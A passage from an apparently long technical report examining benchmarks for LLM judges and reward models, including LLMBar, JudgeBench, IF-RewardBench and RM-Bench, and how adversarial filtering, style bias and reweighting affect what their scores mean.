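The worse response in a Neighbor pair (134 pairs) is a good answer to the wrong question. For an instruction $I$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the researchers retrieve a second instruction

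$$I' = \underset{I'' \in \mathcal{D},\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two instructions (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. In words, $I'$ is the most similar instruction in the dataset that is still below the threshold. Without the threshold, the search could return a paraphrase of $I$, and a good answer to a paraphrase would also be a good answer to $I$.

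The better response is LLaMA-7B's answer to the instruction $I$. The worse response is the dataset's existing answer to a neighboring instruction, $I'$. That answer comes from a stronger source: OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for Alpaca, people for OpenAssistant, and ChatGPT for ShareGPT. In one example, $I$ asked for the surface area of a cube with side 4, and $I'$ asked how to calculate the surface area of a cube. LLaMA-7B answered "144", which the researchers corrected to "96". The worse response explains that the area is $6s^2$ but never calculates it for a side of 4.

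For GPTInst (92 pairs), the researchers prompted GPT-4 to write a similar instruction whose correct answer would resemble a correct answer to the original without being one. ChatGPT then answered the new instruction. The researchers also tried having ChatGPT write the instructions, but it nearly always failed. GPT-4 usually swapped one phrase for a related one, so these pairs are less varied than those in Neighbor. In one pair, the user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means. The better response says it means dealing with small tasks before large ones, and the worse response explains "bigger fish to fry".

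For GPTOut (47 pairs), GPT-4 wrote responses that were supposed to look correct but be unhelpful, without needing a second instruction. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad, such as an explanation of why 4/16 equals 1/4 that described the number 4 as playing hide and seek. In one pair included in the benchmark, the user asks for a nickname. The better response first asks for an interesting fact about the user, while the worse one offers the nickname "Nickname".

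The researchers wrote the 46 Manual pairs themselves, drawing on the other three methods. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The better response is a single sentence saying there was an independence referendum. The worse one is a paragraph about Catalonia's location, language, economy and independence movement that doesn't mention the vote.

### Filtering against ChatGPT

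Many candidate pairs made in these ways are too easy to fool any judge. To find the difficult ones, Zeng and colleagues had four ChatGPT-based judges compare the responses in both orders, which gave eight votes per pair. They kept a pair only if at most four of the eight votes were correct. Then they checked the remaining pairs by hand and edited or discarded any with a problem.

This procedure, called adversarial filtering, makes ChatGPT's own score hard to interpret. Suppose a judge consistently gets the same 10% of the candidates wrong. After filtering against that judge, only those 10% remain, so the judge scores 0% on the finished benchmark. It would also score 0% if it had been wrong on half the candidates, so the score is a poor measure of how often the judge makes mistakes.

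Filtering also makes comparisons with other judges unfair. Suppose judges A and B are each wrong on 20% of the candidate pairs and their mistakes are unrelated. If the researchers keep only the pairs that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, even though they were equally accurate on the full set. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their filter makes the adversarial set harder for ChatGPT. For any other judge, the effect depends on how many of ChatGPT's mistakes it shares.

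Luck accounts for a smaller part of the low score. A judge that flipped a coin for each of its eight votes would get only 39% of them right on the surviving pairs, because the filter removes the pairs on which it happened to do well. But if someone ran it again on the same pairs, its score would return to 50%, so a score that stays low on new runs must come from mistakes the judge repeats.

### Results in 2023

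The table shows accuracy averaged over both presentation orders, so guessing scores 50%. The last column weights the four adversarial subsets equally.

| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4, with rules | 95.5 | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4, with rules, metrics and reference | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |
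| PaLM2, plain prompt | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, plain prompt | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Falcon-180B, plain prompt | 76.0 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 47.6 |

GPT-4 scored 93.5% on Natural but only 64.2% on Neighbor. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 fell far below chance on the adversarial set. The filtering did not use LLaMA-2, so its low score means it shares many of ChatGPT's mistakes. Falcon scored close to chance, with 47.6% on the plain prompt and 51.4% with rules, although Zeng and colleagues also describe it as worse than chance. Its verdicts often changed with the order of the responses, which pulls a score towards 50%.

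The "rules" are three instructions added to the prompt. The judge should first consider how precisely a response carries out the instruction, then its helpfulness and level of detail; mark down responses that contain more or less than the user asked for; and ignore the order of the responses. These rules raised GPT-4's adversarial average from 73.1% to 80.8%. Most of the gain came from Neighbor and GPTInst, while GPTOut improved by about one point. ChatGPT's average fell from 32.0% to 30.6%.

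The best prompt overall also had GPT-4 write up to three questions specific to the instruction (the "metrics") and its own answer to the instruction (the "reference") before judging. This raised accuracy on Neighbor to 85.4% but lowered it on GPTOut to 72.3%. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict lowered the adversarial average from 80.8% to 76.6%. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 often favored the more polished response even more strongly in its written reasoning than in its plain verdicts.

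One argument for adversarial pairs is that they distinguish judges that score similarly on ordinary pairs. Zeng and colleagues found that judges using different models and prompts scored similarly on three earlier benchmarks but very differently on LLMBar. However, the earlier benchmarks have noisy labels, which would also make judges' scores more similar, so the planted wrong responses may not explain the whole difference.

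### Scores on newer models

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, ran 15 judges on LLMBar's adversarial set. They report only each judge's overall accuracy on the 319 pairs, so their results don't show which subsets are still difficult. Gemini-3-Flash came first with 88.7%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, both with 88.1%.

Those scores are not much higher than GPT-4's were in 2023. When every pair is weighted equally, as in Wen and colleagues' scoring, GPT-4 scored 81.0% with rules and 84.5% with its best prompt. The comparison with the prompted models is reasonably fair, because Wen and colleagues' prompt also tells the judge to put instruction following first. There isn't much room for improvement either. When two of LLMBar's authors independently labelled 60 adversarial pairs, they agreed on 57 (95%). Wen and colleagues conclude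 that LLMBar is approaching saturation.

Small models have improved much more. Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, scores 78.7%, whereas LLaMA-2, with 70 billion, scored far below chance in 2023. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 2024, scores only 43.9%, less than half the score of the Skywork reward model of the same size. So a small model can learn to get these pairs right, but that doesn't mean it judges well in general. LLMBar has been public since 2023, and some newer models may have trained on it or on similar pairs. Tan and colleagues suspect something similar happened with RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs, where the best reward model reached 97%.

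### From a low score to surface cues

Some pairs in LLMBar have a wrong gold label, some have a worse response that doesn't look better than the other one, and some are hard for reasons unrelated to how the responses look. So when a judge picks the worse response, the usual inference that it did so because of how the response looks is not justified for every pair.

#### Is the gold label right?

The 95% agreement between experts is strong evidence that the labels are mostly right. However, the experts co-wrote the paper, although they did not build the set, so they presumably shared the builders' idea of what following an instruction means. Some readers would have a different idea. For example, "smaller fish to fry" is not a standard idiom, and a judge could reasonably guess that the user had misremembered "bigger fish to fry" and would want that explained.

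One GPTOut pair is even more doubtful. The user lists the numbers 1 to 8 and asks for a sentence that reflects their order. The response labeled better lists the numbers and says someone counted them in ascending order. The response labeled worse says they run from smallest to largest. Both sentences reflect the order, so it is hard to see why a judge should lose a point for preferring the second.

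One of the added rules is against responses that contain more or less than the user asked for, which is close to the criterion the researchers used to label the pairs. Some of GPT-4's improvement with the rules may have come from learning this criterion. If so, some of its earlier mistakes came from using a different standard from LLMBar's, such as preferring fuller answers, rather than from being misled by polish.

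#### Does the worse response look better?

The recipes make this likely but don't guarantee it. The paragraph about Catalonia fits the description well because it is longer and more detailed than the one-sentence answer. "Nickname" doesn't fit because it isn't polished.

The filter doesn't help here, because it keeps every pair that ChatGPT got wrong, whatever the reason. When the cube pair passed the filter, the response labelled as better still gave the wrong number, "144". ChatGPT had mostly voted for the other response, an explanation with the right formula, which was arguably the correct choice. The researchers fixed the number afterwards, so those votes were on a different pair from the one in the benchmark.

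Scores far below 50% are better evidence. LLaMA-2 scored 19.0% on Neighbor, so something about the worse responses leads it to choose them. That could be polish or some real merit, and we can't tell which from the score.

#### Does anything else make the pair hard?

In Neighbor pairs, the better response usually comes from a weaker writer. The hand checks should have removed outright errors such as "144", but "96" is still a number with no working. A judge that prefers the explanation may be responding to its substance rather than its polish, and the Neighbor score is the same either way.

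A judge also has to detect that the worse response answers a different question. If it misses this, both responses seem relevant, and it reasonably picks the worse one because it is better written. Such a judge could score far below chance because it reads the instruction carelessly, even if it doesn't give style too much weight.

The prompting results suggest that different judges failed for different reasons. Adding rules to the prompt improved GPT-4 on Neighbor by 14.5 points, LLaMA-2 by 5.6 and ChatGPT by 1.5. GPT-4 could apparently detect many of the mismatches but gave them too little weight without the rules. ChatGPT still mostly chose the worse response, so it may not have detected the mismatches at all, or it may have been bad at following instructions about how to judge.

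GPT-4 wrote all the worse responses in GPTOut, and Zeng and colleagues warn that this may give it an unfair advantage as a judge. It could equally be a disadvantage, since LLM judges tend to favor their own output, which here is always the wrong choice. The scores show no clear sign of either effect. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 beats PaLM2 by 13.8 points on GPTOut and by 9.8 to 13.1 points on the other three subsets. But GPTOut has only 47 pairs, so a moderate effect would be easy to miss.

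Zeng and colleagues also built harder sets outside the main benchmark, and two of them show that a judge can fail for other reasons. In one, each instruction includes a constraint on the wording of the response. A weaker model's response happens to meet the constraint, while a better-written one does not. GPT-4 with rules scored 46.6%. To do well, it had to check the constraint correctly and avoid favoring the better writing, and we can't tell from the score which of these it failed at.

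The other set consists of two-digit additions in base 9. GPT-4 with rules chose the correct answer only 21.3% of the time, compared with 63.9% for additions in base 10. One answer to an addition problem can't look much more polished than another, so GPT-4 was most likely adding in base 10. When it wrote its own metrics and reference answer first, it scored 93.5%. If these problems had been part of an adversarial subset, the 21.3% would have looked like strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on surface cues.

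### Hard pairs with no planted cue

JudgeBench takes its labels from questions with checkable answers. It is difficult, but its responses were not written to mislead the judge. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They therefore had GPT-4o write the responses and kept only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

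Using one model for both responses should also keep them similar in style. If the responses came from different models, a judge might recognize the stronger model's style or favor its own model's output, and the weaker model's mistakes might be too obvious. The benchmark has 350 pairs in four domains:

- 154 knowledge pairs, from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with up to ten options each
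- 98 reasoning pairs, from the logic puzzles and similar problems in LiveBench
- 56 mathematics pairs, from the competition problems in LiveBench
- 42 coding pairs, from the programming contest problems in LiveCodeBench

The table gives some of the original results. Except in the first row, the LLM judges use a prompt that has them write their own answer before comparing the two responses.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
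|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |

The reward model in the last row has the same overall score as Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Tan and colleagues conclude from results like this that reward models can match much more powerful LLMs. But under JudgeBench's strict rule, an LLM judge guessing at random would score 25% and a reward model would score 50%, so the same score is more impressive from an LLM judge.

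Reward model scores also help show how hard pairs differ from deceptive ones. A judge that can't solve a hard problem should score at chance, not below it, because nothing makes the wrong response seem better. Tan and colleagues tested five reward models on JudgeBench's four domains, and none of the 20 scores is below 50%. Four of the five models scored exactly 50% on coding. On LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, the two AlpacaFarm reward models scored 17.9% and 38.1%. Those models are older and weaker, but weakness alone would have left them near 50%. The same check doesn't work for LLM judges on JudgeBench, because their scores below 50% may come from contradictory verdicts.

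Tan and colleagues also had four of the LLMs answer the questions directly. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The close match is partly a coincidence, because solving a problem and choosing between two solutions have different chance levels. Still, models that solve more problems also tend to judge more pairs correctly, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in the problems. The two scores differ more within domains. In coding, GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the problems but judged only 59.5% of the pairs correctly, while in mathematics it solved 58.9% and judged 75.0% correctly.

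JudgeBench also has a selection effect, because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently. To measure it, they built another 270 pairs from Claude-3.5-Sonnet's responses. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs to 44.8% on the Claude pairs. GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%, so the ranking of the two judges depends on which model wrote the responses.

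#### Newer evidence on JudgeBench

o3-mini came out in early 2025, and stronger reasoning models have followed it, so the best current judges probably score well above 80.9%. They have no room to improve on coding, where o3-mini already got every pair right.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of why LLM judges disagree, included 617 of the 620 JudgeBench pairs in the GPT-4o and Claude sets combined. Its 21 judges ranged from very small models to some of the largest open ones, such as Kimi K3. On 166 of the pairs (27%), at least a third of the judges that chose a response disagreed with the majority. No more than two thirds of the choices on those pairs can be right, so the judges' average accuracy on all 617 pairs can't exceed about 91%, though the best judges could score higher. Each judge saw each pair in only one order when choosing a winner, which is more lenient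 than Tan and colleagues' scoring.

The same study offers a rough check on whether same-model pairs lack surface differences. The judges compared the responses in each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity, formatting and factual accuracy, and an answer counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. When two judges agreed on the winner of a JudgeBench pair, both gave a stable answer for an average of 15.7% of the attributes. The figure was 35.1% on RewardBench, where the two responses often come from different sources, so JudgeBench pairs do seem to contain fewer obvious differences of any kind. However, the figure was also low (15.1%) for a dataset of summaries, so short texts or similar content may matter as much as coming from the same model.

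#### Instruction following without the decoy

JudgeBench and LLMBar test different skills, so comparing their scores can't show how much difficulty the planted response adds. IF-RewardBench is closer to LLMBar because it also tests whether judges can recognize which response follows instructions. Wen and colleagues collected 842 instructions, broke each into a checklist of requirements, and used one model to write all the responses to a given instruction. Human annotators, or scripts where available, checked every requirement. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more.

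Annotators then removed pairs in which the responses differed a lot in style or writing quality, or the worse response was better written. This is nearly the opposite of how LLMBar was built. The filtering also left little connection between length and quality, as the better response was longer in 49.35% of pairs.

Judges rank all the responses to each instruction, and Wen and colleagues report the Kendall correlation between this ranking and the gold preferences. A correlation of 1 means that every pair is in the right order, and random ranking would give 0. Without ties, a correlation of $\tau$ means that $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs are in the right order, which gives the approximate percentages in the last column.

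| Judge | LLMBar Adversarial, accuracy | IF-RewardBench, correlation | Pairs in the right order, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.7% | 0.513 | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3% | 0.456 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1% | 0.288 | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 0.133 | 57% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 78.7% | 0.097 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.9% | 0.000 | 50% |

Every judge except Llama does better on the set with planted wrong responses. The Skywork reward model nearly ties for first on LLMBar but is only slightly better than guessing on IF-RewardBench. It can recognize a response that answers the wrong question, but it often can't tell which of two similar responses breaks one of five requirements. So a high score on an adversarial subset is poor evidence that a judge is good at the underlying skill.

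Much of the difficulty seems to be in noticing mistakes. Even when given the checklist, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 score of only 0.50 for identifying requirements that a response had broken, compared with 0.88 for those it had met. (F1 combines the share of real cases a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct.) People scored 0.74 and 0.92. If judges miss this many violations in plain pairs, the same weakness probably causes some of their errors on LLMBar.

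IF-RewardBench also contains a group of pairs on which most judges score far below chance, although nobody deliberately made the worse response more attractive. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) often conflicts with the user's request in these pairs, and the gold label favors the response that obeys the system prompt. GLM-4.6 had a correlation of −0.568, which means it put only about 22% of the pairs in the right order, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got about 26% right. Those percentages are close to LLaMA-2's 19.0% on Neighbor, but Wen and colleagues attribute them to a different mistake, the judges' tendency to prefer the response that did what the user had asked.

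## Pairs that set style against correctness

In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the two responses differ in both content and polish, so it's unclear which difference caused a wrong verdict. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by producing each correct and each incorrect response in three styles, from plain to elaborate, and comparing correct with incorrect responses in every combination of styles. If a reward model prefers the correct response when both are plain but the incorrect one when it is longer and formatted, style is the likely cause.

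One example asks about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong answer is the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a reward model, scored the correct answer only slightly higher, at 4.48 against 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

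### One answer in three styles

RM-Bench has 1,381 prompts in four domains:

- Chat has 183 factual questions. GPT-4o wrote the correct answers, and the researchers prompted a model to insert factual errors into them. Annotators then checked both versions.
- Math has 529 problems and Code has 228. GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt, using known answers or unit tests to tell them apart.
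- Safety has 157 harmless requests that sound alarming and 284 harmful ones. For the harmless requests, GPT-4o wrote both the helpful answer and, with instructions to be over-cautious, the refusal. For the harmful ones, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer.

(The paper's table of statistics lists only 129 chat prompts, but the published chat accuracies fit 183.)

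As in JudgeBench, the same model wrote both responses in nearly every pair. The exceptions are the harmful requests, where two different models wrote them, so a reward model could tell the responses apart without judging safety.

GPT-4o normally writes detailed answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. The researchers had it remove the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarize that version to make a concise one. In Chat, the correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise style, 351 in the detailed style and 423 with Markdown. In Code, the averages are 503, 628 and 664, so the styles differ much less in length.

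A chat answer nine times as long as another contains more information. A reader might reasonably prefer a full answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence, so RM-Bench's "style" covers more than appearance. Rewriting an answer in another style can also change its error. One coding task asks for a function that rounds to the nearest integer, with ties going away from zero. The concise wrong answer calls Python's built-in `round`, which handles ties differently. The detailed wrong answer adds the false claim that `round` sends ties away from zero. A careful judge has one more mistake to notice, but the claim may lead a careless judge to trust the code.

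### The matrix and its three scores

Each response has three styles, so each prompt gives nine comparisons. The rows below give the style of the correct response, and the columns give the style of the incorrect one.

| Correct response | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
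| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy when the correct response has style $i$ and the incorrect one has style $j$, numbering the styles from 1 (concise) to 3 (Markdown). Then

$$\text{Easy} = \frac{a_{21}+a_{31}+a_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{Normal} = \frac{a_{11}+a_{22}+a_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac{a_{12}+a_{13}+a_{23}}{3}$$

The correct response is more elaborate than the incorrect one in Easy pairs and less elaborate in Hard pairs. The full matrix pairs every correct response with every incorrect one, giving nine combinations, so across the whole matrix a response's style does not predict whether it is correct.

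LLMBar has no equivalent of the Normal score. A judge can do badly on Hard because it can't find the error or because it finds the error but gives style more weight. On Normal, the two responses have the same style, so a low score there means the judge often can't tell which response is correct. If it does well on Normal and badly on Hard, it can detect many of the errors, but style is changing its verdicts.

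### Results by domain

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of the 36 reward models in the full results, at 70.1. It scored 89.0 on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard. Here are its scores by domain:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Drop from Normal to Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 46.1 |
| Math | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 37.6 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 26.2 |
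| Safety, should respond | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 | 3.8 |
| Safety, should refuse | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 1.7 |

The Hard scores in Chat, Math and Code are all around 30%, but for different reasons. In Chat, Skywork picks the correct answer in four pairs out of five when the styles match, but its accuracy drops 46 points when the wrong answer is more elaborate. In Code, it does only a little better than guessing even with matched styles, so a fairly small style bias is enough to take it well below 50%. Training it to ignore style might fix most of its chat errors but would leave it close to guessing on code.

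The three versions of a coding answer are so similar in length that the smaller drop in Code doesn't show that Skywork is less sensitive to style there. Safety responses differ in length even more than chat answers do, yet style hardly affects the result, probably because it is much easier to see whether a response refuses or complies than to spot a wrong step in a proof.

Safety also has a lot of influence on the overall Hard score. Skywork averages 93.4 on Hard across the two kinds of safety prompt and 31.0 across the other three domains. The published 46.6 is a weighted average of these two figures, with safety counting for one quarter. Someone choosing a reward model for a mathematics tutor would learn very little from the overall score.

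Nemotron-4-340B-Reward outputs separate scores for several qualities, including correctness and verbosity, which could in principle keep length from affecting its judgment of correctness. Liu and colleagues plotted these two scores for the concise and detailed plain-text responses. The correctness score clearly separated right from wrong responses only in Safety. In Math and Code the two groups overlapped heavily, so the separate score didn't help where the model couldn't detect the error.

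### What the 46.6% figure means

The abstract of *RM-BENCH* describes 46.6% as the "average performance" of state-of-the-art models under interference from style. The figure is the Hard score of one model, Skywork, which has the best average across Easy, Normal and Hard. The mean Hard score of all 36 models is 43.9%, and ten of them score above 50%. The highest Hard score is 69.6%, from tulu-v2.5-dpo-13b-hh-rlhf-60k, a chat model trained with DPO that ranks 21st on average accuracy.

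That model also shows why Hard accuracy alone is not enough to choose a judge. It scores 69.6 on Hard, 63.0 on Normal and only 53.6 on Easy. It does worse when the correct response is longer and better formatted, so it seems to be biased towards plain responses.

### Estimating the weight of style

A simple model can put a number on this bias. Suppose a judge picks the correct response when

$$m + bs + \varepsilon > 0$$

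where $m$ is the substance margin (how strongly the difference in content favors the correct response, on average), $b$ is the style weight, and $s$ is the correct response's style advantage: 1 on Easy, 0 on Normal and −1 on Hard. The noise $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that differs between pairs and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of that distribution, the expected scores are

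$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(m+b), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(m), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(m-b)$$

and the style weight follows from Easy and Hard:

$$b = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Easy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Hard})}{2}$$

For Skywork, $\Phi^{-1}(0.890)$ is 1.23 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.466)$ is −0.09, so $b$ is about 0.66 and $m$ is about 0.57. The Hard score falls just below 50% because the effect of style ($b$) is slightly larger than the average effect of substance ($m$). For SOLAR, the chat model that beat Starling on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the same calculation gives $b \approx -0.16$. The style weights here and below are this report's own calculations; Liu and colleagues don't report them.

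| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Style weight $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 0.66 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 | 0.46 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 0.36 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | −0.16 |
| tulu-v2.5-dpo-13b-hh-rlhf-60k | 53.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 62.1 | −0.21 |
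| tulu-v2.5-13b-chatbot-arena-2023-rm | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 | 1.07 |

The model is crude. It predicts a Normal score of 71.6 for Skywork, which actually scores 74.7, and 63.6 for SOLAR, which actually scores 67.6. This is probably because it treats the effect of style as the same for every pair. It also treats the step from concise to Markdown as no bigger than the step from concise to detailed. But it is good enough to compare judges and to show the direction of each one's style bias.

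The reward model in the last row scores responses almost entirely by style. It was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. It is barely better than guessing when the two responses match in style, and when their styles differ it picks the more elaborate response about 86% of the time, whether or not that response is correct.

Both the votes and the training method affect whether a model leans towards elaborate responses. Liu and colleagues tested four pairs of models, each made up of an ordinary reward model and a DPO model trained on the same preferences. With HH-RLHF as the training data, the ordinary model leaned towards elaborate responses (69.2 on Easy and 49.7 on Hard) and the DPO model leaned the other way. With Nectar, the DPO model leaned towards elaborate responses much more than the ordinary model did, scoring 86.7 rather than 61.5 on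 Easy and 25.4 rather than 45.4 on Hard. The only consistent change was on Normal, where the DPO model scored higher in all four pairs, by 1.6 to 8.8 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO models have promise as reward models, and the Normal scores are the best evidence for it, since style can't have produced that gain.

### Passing Hard with the opposite bias

A judge that ignores content and always picks the plainer response scores 100% on Hard, where the plainer response is always correct, and 0% on Easy. If it guesses when the styles match, it averages 50% overall. A judge that always picks the more elaborate response also averages 50%, with the Easy and Hard scores swapped. Neither judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one, yet the first would look perfect if only Hard were reported.

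Milder versions of this appear in RM-Bench's results. The three models with the highest Hard scores all score higher on Hard than on Easy. They are the two DPO models with negative style weights in the table and RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA-v1. SOLAR's math results show how much a preference for plain solutions can raise a Hard score. SOLAR gets 60.0% on Hard, more than twice Skywork's 28.4%, but only 52.3% on Normal and 44.5% on Easy. It is therefore close to guessing at which solution is right, and its Hard score comes from favoring plain solutions rather than from resisting misleading style.

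SOLAR doesn't just prefer plain writing, though. In Chat it has the best Normal score of all 36 models, 82.7%, along with 80.3% on Hard and 72.9% on Easy. Its good results on LLMBar's adversarial pairs could therefore come from skill, a preference for plain writing, or both. LLMBar has no matching set of pairs in which the better response is the polished one, so its scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

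Attempts to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can also create a preference for short ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models whose developers had curated the training data for this purpose, and some of them preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones. An older model, based on DeBERTa, still preferred long answers.

The average over all nine combinations is harder to inflate in this way than the Hard score. In the model above, when $m$ is positive, a style weight in either direction lowers the average. The difference between Easy and Hard accuracy shows the direction of the judge's style bias. Liu and colleagues use Hard accuracy in Chat to predict how much a trained policy will rely on style, and a developer who follows them should also check Easy accuracy before concluding that a reward model is unbiased.

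### Eighty-seven attributes instead of one

Cao and colleagues fitted a similar model with many more terms. Their *JudgeProfile* study uses 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources, including RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which supplies a small part of the total. All 21 judges, which range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, picked a winner in every pair and compared the responses on each of the 87 attributes. The attribute comparisons alone took 182.7 million model calls.

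Cao and colleagues then predicted each judge's choice of winner from its own attribute judgments:

$$P(\text{judge picks A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c + \sum_k w_k d_k)}}$$

Here $d_k$ is 1 if the judge picks response A as having more of attribute $k$, −1 if it picks B, and 0 if it gave no clear answer or changed its answer when the order of the responses changed. The weight $w_k$ measures how much the attribute contributes to the prediction, and $c$ is a constant. These weights describe a judge's behavior and may not match how it reaches a decision. For a given judge, they are fairly stable across different halves of the data, but they vary between judges. For instance, Gemma-4-31B gives instruction adherence more weight than correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gives empathy more weight than correctness.

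Cao and colleagues found that judges often agree about the attributes even when they choose different winners. After they excluded two small judges with severe position bias, agreement on attributes was 85.9% when judges chose different winners and 91.9% when they chose the same one. They conclude that judges disagree partly because they weight the attributes differently. For one pair of home-workout plans, all 19 judges rated plan B more specific, and all 18 with a stable answer rated plan A more insightful, but the 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which plan was better.

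The high agreement figure counts an attribute only when each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which happened for about 22% of attributes when the judges chose different winners. When Cao and colleagues also counted unclear answers as a category and corrected for chance, the judges agreed less on attributes than on winners. Agreement was also much lower on the attributes that matter most for RM-Bench. Judges who chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy in 64.2% of cases and on final-answer correctness in 66.0%, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. So some disagreements are about priorities, but many are still about which response is right.

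#### Reweighting on RM-Bench

If a judge identifies the attributes well but weighs them badly, better weights should improve its accuracy. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments fixed, learned new weights from the gold labels on 75% of each source, and tested them on the rest. Mean accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and each of the 21 judges improved on average. The largest gain by far was on RM-Bench, where the mean rose from 65.1% to 94.4% and Kimi-K3 rose from 83.6% to 99.7% (285 of 286 test pairs).

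This result is much weaker evidence of a cure for style bias than it appears, because all 1,146 RM-Bench pairs in the study set a concise correct response against an incorrect one with detail and Markdown. These pairs come only from the top-right cell of the matrix. The longer response is correct in only 3.8% of them, so a rule that picks the shorter one would score about 96%, higher than the average judge after reweighting. Cao and colleagues also suggest that the responses differ so clearly in style that attribute judgments can predict the label, and they say that the other style combinations would need separate tests.

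Eleven of the 87 attributes concern correctness, so some judges may have improved by giving those more weight. The data can't distinguish this from a preference for plainness, because in this cell the correct response is also the plain one. Testing the same weights on Easy pairs would help, since accuracy there should fall sharply if the weights mostly reward plainness.

On JudgeBench, whose pairs have few obvious differences in style, reweighting lowered mean accuracy from 73.2% to 70.9%. Kimi-K3 fell from 93.5% (144 of 154 correct) to 80.5% (124). Cao and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each source, so Kimi-K3 did worse even with weights learned from JudgeBench labels. A judge's overall verdict probably uses reasoning about the problem that a weighted sum of attribute judgments loses. This fits the pattern across judges, where nine of the ten that started above 80% on JudgeBench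 got worse and eight of the other eleven improved.

The scores before reweighting measure how well current judges handle RM-Bench's most lopsided comparison, in which a plain correct answer is paired with an elaborate wrong one. Kimi-K3 and Muse-Glimmer-30B led with 83.6%, and Mistral-Small-24B scored 29.7%. Even the best of these judges picked the wrong answer in about one pair in six. Without scores on pairs with matched styles, it's unclear how many of those errors came from style and how many from failing to notice the mistake.

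### What debiasing does to each score

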